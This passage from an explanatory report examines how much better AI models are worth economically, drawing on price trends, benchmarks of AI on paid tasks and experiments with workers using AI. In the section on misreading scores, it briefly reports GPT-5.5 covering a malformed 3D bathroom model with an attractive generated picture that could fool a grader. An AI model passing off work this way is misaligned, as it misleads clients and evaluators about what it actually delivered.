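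High revenue also doesn't mean high profit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, or about half or more of its revenue run rate.

### How quickly a lead loses its price

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

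Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. The cost of reaching a given score drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. That is plausible, but engineers may also find the easiest savings first, which would produce the same pattern. Sellers may also be accepting losses to win customers.

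Estimates of how fast prices fall vary with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year for a fixed level of performance. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper*, using an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task. Even at the slowest of these rates, a seller would have little time to profit from a capability that never improved.

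Much of the pressure on prices comes from rivals. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released competitive models at much lower prices within eight days in July 2026. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, also limit what sellers can charge. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models. Martindale (2026) argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that such rapid price falls make loyalty to one vendor less attractive to buyers.

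Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they seem, because those companies' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This should help the companies keep customers, but it won't necessarily protect their margins, because competition can push prices down if everyone's costs fall.

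However, customers don't stay at a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive, and IMD describes users whose bills keep rising even as each capability gets cheaper. Presumably some are paying for better models and others for longer tasks. A leading company can keep earning a premium, but only if it keeps producing something new to sell.

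### Whether cheaper models catch up

In DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the investor Paul Kedrosky argues that AI is becoming a commodity, and he expects price to become the main difference between models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best model once scored 26% higher than the model at the 90th percentile, but that lead has shrunk to 6%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero. A lead of a few points could be worth little in one job and a great deal in another.

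Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a more formal case that the gap will close. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts text, and use the estimate

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing removes only 30% of the loss above 1.7, and each further tenfold increase removes less in absolute terms.

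They then compare a company that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. In their formula, the gap between the two models' losses widens for about 3.3 years and then shrinks. By year ten it is less than half its peak, even though the leader is spending about $340 million.

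The argument assumes that both companies have the same algorithms, but a leader can keep its best methods secret. It also concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves. They also show that even if the gap in loss shrinks, a leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with many steps, because small errors add up as they do in O-ring work.

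Their evidence is mixed. They used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models' scores and prices. The best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) was quickly catching up in score with the best model at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow. Cheap access to good models may therefore spread faster than the ability to train them.

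### Easy work and scarce chips

Buyers can use a better model for only some of their work. In the version of the heat-pump report where only mistakes in the ten steps with figures do serious damage, using the new model for every step raises a report's average value from 59% to 90% of full value. Using it for those ten steps alone raises the average to 89%. The firm gets almost all of the improvement by using the new model for a quarter of the steps, and a seller that charges by use loses three quarters of its potential sales.

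The supply of chips also limits sales. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every answer uses computing capacity, and Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. The seller of the best model may have to turn customers away, which leaves some of them to the seller of the second best. Rosen noticed a similar limit on concerts, which are better in a moderate-sized hall than in Yankee Stadium.

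But a shortage of chips can keep prices up. Adler's price war requires a rival with enough capacity to take the leader's customers. If the rival has no spare capacity either, neither company has to sell near cost. The best model's limited capacity can then go to whoever will pay most for it, usually the users with the most at stake. The assignment model applies here too, with hours of computing in place of executives.

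Anthropic seems to expect demand to keep growing. Its filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. If chips become plentiful before then, competition will push prices down while Anthropic's costs stay fixed.

### Contests where only rank counts

Gundlach and colleagues make an exception for contests. Two sprinters may differ by a hundredth of a second, but only one wins. Lawsuits, auctions and some kinds of trading work similarly, because the reward depends on beating the other side rather than on how good the work is.

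Small advantages also add up when a contest has many rounds. A side that wins each round 55% of the time wins a majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time. A model that is slightly better at each decision can therefore be worth a lot to a competitor. The advantage can shrink if both sides approach perfect play.

Much of this value is a transfer from one competitor to another. Suppose two companies are fighting over a $10 million claim, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one buys a better model that raises its chance to 60%, the purchase is worth $1 million to it. The other side's chance falls to 40%, so it will also pay up to $1 million to get back to 50%. Once both have bought the model, each has the same chance as before, and the seller may have collected $2 million.

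A contest can still produce something useful. Better arguments on both sides may lead to a fairer verdict, and a race between two drug companies may bring a treatment to patients sooner. An estimate of the model's value should include those benefits but exclude the prize, since somebody would have won it anyway.

### Counting value and revenue separately

Suppose the best existing model gets 98% of steps right and is nearly free, and a company releases one that gets 99% right. Over one year, firms use the new model for a million heat-pump reports, and both sides use it in ten lawsuits like the one above.

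The improvement saves $37 million a year on the reports, and the new model's seller could collect up to that amount. The seller could also collect up to $20 million from the lawsuits, where the users as a group gain nothing. Its revenue could therefore reach $57 million, though the improvement creates only $37 million of value.

If a rival then releases an equally good model priced close to its running cost, the seller's premium disappears in both markets. The firms still save $37 million a year on their reports and now keep all of it. An investor who judged the improvement by the seller's revenue would have overestimated its value at first and would now conclude it was worth nothing.

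## Evidence from AI working alone on paid tasks

The savings on the heat-pump report depend on how reliably we assumed AI does each step. Researchers can test such assumptions by giving AI models work that people do for a living and asking experienced workers whether they would accept the result. Success rates vary widely between these studies. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in one study and 2.5% of the projects in another.

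### Thousands of tasks from O*NET

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways AI progress could reach ordinary work. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. In a rising tide, models improve gradually on short and long tasks alike.

The researchers, based at MIT, started with the 18,786 tasks in the US government's O*NET database. They used GPT-4 to identify 11,768 tasks that a language model could help a worker finish in at least 10% less time. They then used GPT-5 to write examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for a written answer. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Five models answered each example in up to 700 words, drawn from a pool of 41 models released between June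 2023 and August 2025.

The judges came from Prolific, an online survey platform. They lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each judge confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then rated the five answers without knowing that AI had written them. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and other signs of carelessness. The final data contained 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, which reflects how a manager would view the answer.

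| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | Usable without edits, and at least minimally sufficient | 60.0% |
| 8 or higher | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

An answer rated 4 to 6 is useful after editing, and one rated 1 to 3 needs substantial or complete rework.

### A gradual rise on average

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models gave a minimally sufficient answer about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70%. Success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks of all lengths from five minutes to 24 hours.

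If the trend continues, models will succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. But their sample includes no 2026 models, and scores on freelance projects have since risen much faster than before.

Success also falls very slowly as tasks get longer. Across all 41 models, the fitted curve is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

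where P is the chance of a minimally sufficient answer and T is the human time in minutes. It gives 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task, which is about 17 hours. Under Ord's half-life formula, 68% at 10 minutes would imply 2% at 100 minutes.

A curve this flat makes time horizons misleading. The time horizon, which is the length of task that models complete at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months in these data, faster than in METR's. But raising the success rate from 60% to 70% on tasks of one length is equivalent here to keeping a 60% success rate on tasks more than 40 times as long. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

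A smooth average can hide jumps on individual tasks. If success rises by ten percentage points, every task may have become slightly more likely to succeed, or one task in ten may have flipped from certain failure to certain success. The survey results don't show which happened, because each model answered each example only once. METR's repeated trials, in which an agent always passed some tasks and always failed others, suggest that flips are common. An employer with one important task could therefore see a sudden change while the average across the economy rises gradually.

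### Why METR's curve is steeper

In METR's data, a model's success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become four to six times as long. On the MIT curve, tasks would have to become more than 100,000 times as long for the success rate to fall that much.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the slope was −1.08, compared with −0.27 for their own data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed METR's slope only to −0.99. Mistakes in the reported times could flatten a curve enough to account for the gap only if the typical report were wrong by a factor of 5.5. Pooling many models doesn't explain the gap either, since the curves for single models are nearly all much flatter than METR's.

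They think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have a definite solution, whereas a manager may accept many different versions of a memo. The slope varies across the 22 job families, and in half of them it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in computer and mathematical jobs it is −0.29, so METR's focus on software can't fully explain the difference.

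The task format probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. METR's agents have to act in a computer environment, where one action can spoil the next, and a program usually checks the outcome. In the MIT study, a model writes one short answer from a brief that already contains the facts. Judges estimated that a person would need 10.6 hours on average, which is long for a 700-word answer. Some judges may have counted research and meetings that the brief made unnecessary, which would make tasks look longer without making them harder for the model.

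The flat curve doesn't rule out O-ring production. Mertens and colleagues show how the two can fit together by supposing that a task of length T contains

N = N₀ × T^γ

critical steps, where N₀ is the number in a task of unit length. A model succeeds if it gets through all N without a fatal mistake. If γ is 0.25, a task ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many critical steps, so hours are a poor measure of how many things can go wrong.

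In this model, the slope of the curve is −γ/σ, where σ measures how much the number of steps an AI can complete before failing varies for reasons other than task length. A flat curve could therefore mean that longer tasks contain few extra critical steps, or that difficulty varies so much between tasks that length has little effect on success. The data on success and length can't distinguish these two explanations.

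### Whole deliverables in GDPval

GDPval, the OpenAI test that supplied the review costs earlier, requires finished files such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a customer quote as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, using a price list and international standards. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

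For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled deliverables from models and professionals, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. In the first results, from October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

Better instructions can also raise a model's win rate. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A company can therefore sometimes get the equivalent of a capability gain without changing models.

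### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added others from elsewhere. The projects include 3D product models, architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. On average, a project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

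An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, it ranged from 0.8% to 2.5% across agents.

| Date | Best AI system | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
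| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest figure comes from Anthropic's own comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Those comparisons also put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at about 20.8%.

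Better models account for only part of the increase. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. By mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

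These budgets allow a rough test of whether using AI would save money. Suppose a client lets AI try first and hires a freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8% and an average price of $633, the client saves an average of $100 per project in freelancer fees. That is less than Fable 5's full budget, even without the cost of checking the work. At 41.3%, the average saving is $261, enough to cover the same budget and about $110 of checking.

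So within months, AI could go from not being worth using on the whole set of projects to being worth trying on all of them. The real threshold could be lower, because most runs stay below the spending limit, or higher, because AI may succeed mostly on low-paying projects. For example, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the first test but earned only 1.2% of the total fees. Anthropic may also have used a different budget for Fable 5.2.

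### Whether gains are larger on bigger pieces of work

By O-ring reasoning, a modest gain on short tasks should become a much larger proportional gain on whole projects. The headline figures seem consistent with this. Success on the MIT tasks rose by about a sixth in 15 months, while the acceptance rate on the Remote Labor Index rose 16-fold in 13 months.

If a single fatal mistake is enough to ruin a project and mistakes are independent, a 2.5% success rate implies an average of 3.7 fatal mistakes per project, and a 41.3% rate implies 0.9, about a fourfold reduction. On a short task that averages 0.1 fatal mistakes, the same reduction would raise success only from 90% to 98%.

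However, the two studies cover different periods and models. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the period with dates available for both, the top score rose by a factor of about 1.6 on GDPval and 1.7 on the Remote Labor Index. Projects in the index are about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, but the proportional gain was hardly any larger.

Task length also doesn't explain why scores on the index are so low. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval. If the index's freelance projects differed only in taking four times as long, and the model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, it would score about 24% on the index. It scored 2.5%. A third test, APEX-Agents, has tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts only two hours on average. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best on GDPval's longer tasks. APEX-Agents' developers had revised the tasks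 to make them harder for AI.

Within the Remote Labor Index, models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but models still couldn't do in mid-2026. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham suspect that many multimedia projects take people a long time because of fiddly details. A machine may be able to handle those details in bulk, so they don't necessarily make failure much more likely.

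The evidence therefore supports only a weak version of the O-ring prediction. Success rates that start near zero can grow many times over, but this would be true of almost any S-shaped curve. For example, if a better model multiplies the odds of success by ten, success rises from 2.5% to 20% on hard work and from 70% to 96% on easier work, whether or not the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of completing each step. Someone estimating the value of a new model should start from the old model's success rate on that kind of work, rather than from the number of hours a person needs.

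### What partial success is worth

AI can do useful work even when its automation rate is low. In the MIT ratings, at least three in ten answers scored from 4 to 6, meaning a worker could use them after editing.

Epoch AI tried to measure partial success on its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). As in Hong's later test, no model met the standard for employees.

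Work that earns 65% of the marks may be worth anything from nothing to most of the price, depending on how much it costs to find and fix its faults. Suppose AI makes one attempt at the heat-pump report and the analyst spends $50 checking it. If a faulty report has to be rewritten for $300, using the old model costs $311 on average, so the firm has the analyst write the report by hand for $300. Using the new model costs $149, a saving of $151. If the analyst can repair a faulty report for $100, the old model costs $137 and the new one $83. Cheaper repair makes both models more valuable, but it cuts the value of the improvement from $151 to $54.

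Some of the failures in the first Remote Labor Index results would have been easy to spot. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. But 46% were of poor quality, and a client may find it quicker to start again than to fix a badly built 3D model.

Mazeika and his co-authors also track progress that falls short of acceptance. They have graders compare deliverables from two AI systems and choose the one closer to completing the project, then convert the choices into Elo scores, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. In the first results, Manus scored about 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 411, with human professionals fixed at 1,000. The 98-point gap means that graders would prefer Manus about 64% of the time, although both systems failed almost every project. Elo can therefore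 show improvement early, while clients would still need to hire someone to do the work.

### How good the work has to be

How much an improvement matters can depend on how good the work has to be. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons with professionals' work, and the standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won or tied 71%. The two are nearly equal for a buyer who needs work as good as a professional's. But GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright, against 50% for the standard version, so the difference is much larger for a buyer who needs work better than a professional's.

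In the MIT study, raising the standard from minimally sufficient to better than average cuts the success rate from 60% to 27%. If attempts were independent, a firm that can recognise good work and retry until it gets it would need an average of about 1.7 attempts at the lower standard and 3.7 at the higher one. Real attempts are correlated, so the gap is probably wider.

The failure rate falls more slowly when the quality bar is higher. It halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years for minimally sufficient work, and every 3.2 to 4.5 years for work better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues project 2030 success rates of 85% to 96% for work of average quality and 78% to 91% for work that exceeds it.

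Even their highest bar is little evidence of a model's value in contests such as lawsuits, where beating an average worker may be worth nothing. For a routine internal memo, however, the buyer may want only minimally sufficient work, in which case a model that writes better memos has little extra value.

### Ways to misread the scores

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on self-contained tasks. The model gets everything it needs and nothing irrelevant, and it cannot ask questions. An employee often has to work out what the task is, find the right files and persuade a colleague to explain them. Someone would still have to do this work even if a model scored 100%. The most common mistake is to treat the success rate on such tasks as the share of a job that AI can do.

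Missing context can also lower quality on the task itself. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less background, performance fell. A company's policies, its strategy and its history with a client rarely fit into a brief, and outside graders may not notice when an answer conflicts with them. Old tasks can give a model too much information, because a model with web access can look up what has happened since. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks are written from a point in time that has now passed, such as a request to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025.

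Lenient grading inflates low scores the most. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.3%. If the judge passed every good project, it must also have passed about 12% of the bad ones. The same leniency would raise a true score of 60% only to 65%. The judge still ranked the models well, so it may be good enough for choosing between them but not for deciding whether to use AI at all.

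In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge who looked only at the picture would have been wrongly impressed.

Human graders can be lenient too. The MIT judges predicted whether a manager would accept an answer but never had to rely on it themselves. Agreement between graders is only partly reassuring. Graders of the first Remote Labor Index results agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

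The choice of tasks also affects the results. The MIT study removed the 37% of O*NET tasks with little scope for a language model, and it tested only the written part of many that remained. Its highest success rate, 69%, is for installation, maintenance and repair, but this doesn't measure AI's ability to do physical repairs. The Remote Labor Index's choice of tasks instead lowers AI's score. Graders had to be able to view the work in a web browser, so the index excluded back-end programming, one of AI's strengths, and kept a lot of visual design.

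Finally, an average over tasks doesn't give extra weight to the tasks where better AI is worth most. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP. GDPx instead has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, because many everyday tasks already can't justify the price of the best model. This choice makes sense for predicting what a leading AI company can charge, but GDPval's broader selection is a better guide to how many people's work a new model could change.

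## Evidence from people working with AI

Most experiments on AI at work compare people who have an AI model with people who have none, so they show what AI is worth to somebody who has never had it. A firm that already uses AI needs to know how much more its staff would get done with a better model, but only a few studies compare one model with another.

### An experiment with 13 models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Most were recruited through Prolific, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, interpreting a statistical test and comparing vendor contracts. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the results on a seven-point scale.

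In Merali's study, where people did tasks with a chatbot's help, each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8%. That would save $24 on work that uses $300 of an analyst's time. The new model in the heat-pump example saves $204 a report, but there AI does all the writing and the analyst only checks it.

People took 6.3% less time with models trained using ten times as much computing, but that estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali's division of the 8% yearly gain (56% from computing, 44% from better algorithms) is therefore very uncertain. The 8% may also overstate the value of an upgrade. Merali assigned the group without AI the date November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If the calculation includes that group, some of the 8% is the benefit of having any AI at all.

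### How a bonus magnified better grades

Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it got a grade of 5 or more. Averaged over all 13 models, AI raised base pay per minute by $0.56, or 81%, because people finished faster. It also raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. With bonuses included, pay rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Merali attributes 52.6% of that increase to speed and 47.4% to quality.

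Grades rose by only 18%, but this had a large effect on pay because raising a grade from 4 to 5 doubled the pay for a task, while raising it from 2 to 3 or from 5 to 6 added nothing. Merali's averages imply that bonuses added about 6% to base pay without AI and 44% with it. The ratio of total pay to base pay therefore rose by about 36%, twice as much as the grades.

Merali's split slightly overstates the contribution of quality, because people who finish faster also collect their bonuses faster. If people with AI had worked at the speed of the group without it, the same increase in bonuses would have added about $0.27 a minute instead of $0.50.

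A threshold like this can change what work is worth without changing how people do it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang paid some participants $1 for each grade point and gave others an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. ChatGPT had almost the same effect on speed and grades under both schemes. A firm whose client rejects work below a certain standard faces a threshold like the one Merali's participants faced, so it should value a model by how often the work passes.

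### Better models, same finished work

For the analytical tasks, Merali also had graders mark the models' own answers out of 7. The models' scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether they used a small early model or one of the strongest.

People improved the weaker models' answers, which scored about 3.5 without human help, and made the strongest models' answers worse. Merali suggests people stopped working once the result seemed good enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because most answers graded 5 or 6 would have earned the bonus, and submitting one unchanged takes no effort. Perhaps participants couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own version. They may also have asked the model for help with only parts of the task,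 and so never seen its answer to the whole task.

Most of Noy and Zhang's participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their grades were about the same as those of its raw output.

A firm gains nothing from a better model if its staff's edits remove the extra quality. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that AI helped more when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and that people with AI did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was. In Merali's analytical tasks, a firm would have got better work from the strongest models by using their answers unedited.

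### Why tasks with tools gained less

AI raised total pay by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, but by $0.34 on tasks that needed other software, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. These tasks included drawing up a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it, and extracting data from several PDFs of more than 100 pages each. Newer models cut the time these tasks took by 4.8% a year, compared with 10.7% for analytical tasks.

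Participants could only exchange text with the models, which had little access to tools, so they had to copy material into the chat and carry out the suggestions by hand. A more capable model doesn't make those steps faster. AI agents can now open files and use spreadsheets themselves, so the $0.34 figure is a poor estimate of their value.

### The early trials

The first large trials compared AI with no AI, and nearly all used models that are now several generations old. The writing trial is Noy and Zhang's, from early 2023. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise the others in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

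| Work | People | Average effect of AI | Weaker or newer workers | Stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Gained 30–34% | Little change |
| Writing | 453 | 40% less time, 18% better quality | Faster, with better grades | Faster, with the same grades |
| Consulting | 758 | 12% more tasks done, 25% faster | Gained 43% | Gained 17% |
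| Programming | 4,867 | 26% more tasks done | Gained more | Gained less |

In the writing trial, people who did well on a first task without AI tended to do well on the second too if they weren't allowed to use ChatGPT for it. The correlation between their two grades was 0.41. Among people allowed to use ChatGPT for the second task, it was only 0.14, so their first grade was a poor predictor of their second.

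The tasks in these studies suited the models. Noy and Zhang admit that theirs called for clear, generic prose and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. The consulting figures cover only tasks within the model's abilities, and performance could fall on tasks outside them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), 95 freelance programmers did one standard task, writing a very basic web server, which AI made 56% faster. The model had probably seen many such servers in training.

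### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested AI in a harder setting, with 16 developers working on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from these projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

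Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Several things probably contributed to this result. The developers knew their projects so well that the AI could add little to what they knew, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

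METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and could no longer tell how long each task had taken.

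Asking people directly avoids these problems, but the first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), people typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

### Coding agents in ordinary work

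Newer studies count merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that the project has accepted. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%).

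These engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% is roughly the gain from moving from an assistant to an agent. But they chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the prediction missed. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, which eases that concern. Engineers also merged 50% more in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. That figure is weaker evidence, because a busy week of coding increases both tool use and the amount of code merged.

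Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, comes closer to measuring the value of a better model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off everyone's access for 19 days. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

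Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also looked at developers who chose to switch to newer Claude models. Across five such upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points, again indistinguishable from zero.

The share of pull requests merged was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, usually within half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the author was satisfied, but the data don't show how long the author had worked before merging.

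The number of pull requests merged per week has no such ceiling. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. That interval easily includes a 5% gain, which would be worth $7,500 a year for a developer who costs $150,000. These results also don't contradict Merali's. Successive Opus models came out about two months apart, and at 8% a year, two months of progress would cut task times by only 1.4%.

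Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work the older model could already do. They didn't seem to choose harder tasks after upgrading. Their pull requests had descriptions of the same length, mentioned as many files and added new features as often as before. This explanation fits METR's pilot, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 on a difficult research task. Someone fixing small bugs can get almost no value from a model that is worth a lot to someone with a backlog of hard problems.

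Averages could also hide gains that occur on only a few days. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long the changes to OpenAI's Codex program would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of their days.

### Whether AI narrows the gaps between workers

The early trials suggest that AI brings weaker workers closer to stronger ones, and Cruces and colleagues found that it also narrows the gap between people with more and less education. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. The more educated scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI and 0.139 higher with GPT-4.1, a gap about a quarter as large. On follow-up questions answered without AI, people who had just used it did no worse than those who hadn't, but the gap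 between education levels was larger again.

AI can also narrow the gap between workers by making the best ones worse. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an AI assistant. Customers rated the weaker agents more highly than before, but the top fifth received lower ratings and more repeat contacts about the same problem. Agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents left customers waiting longer when using the assistant.

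In other studies, stronger performers gained more from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped those whose businesses were already doing well and hurt the rest. In a study of more than 160,000 software developers, most of the gains went to experienced developers.

In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) explain how both patterns can arise. In their model, a worker does each task personally or hands it to AI. The effect on inequality depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker, and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. In many cases, inequality first falls and then rises as AI improves.

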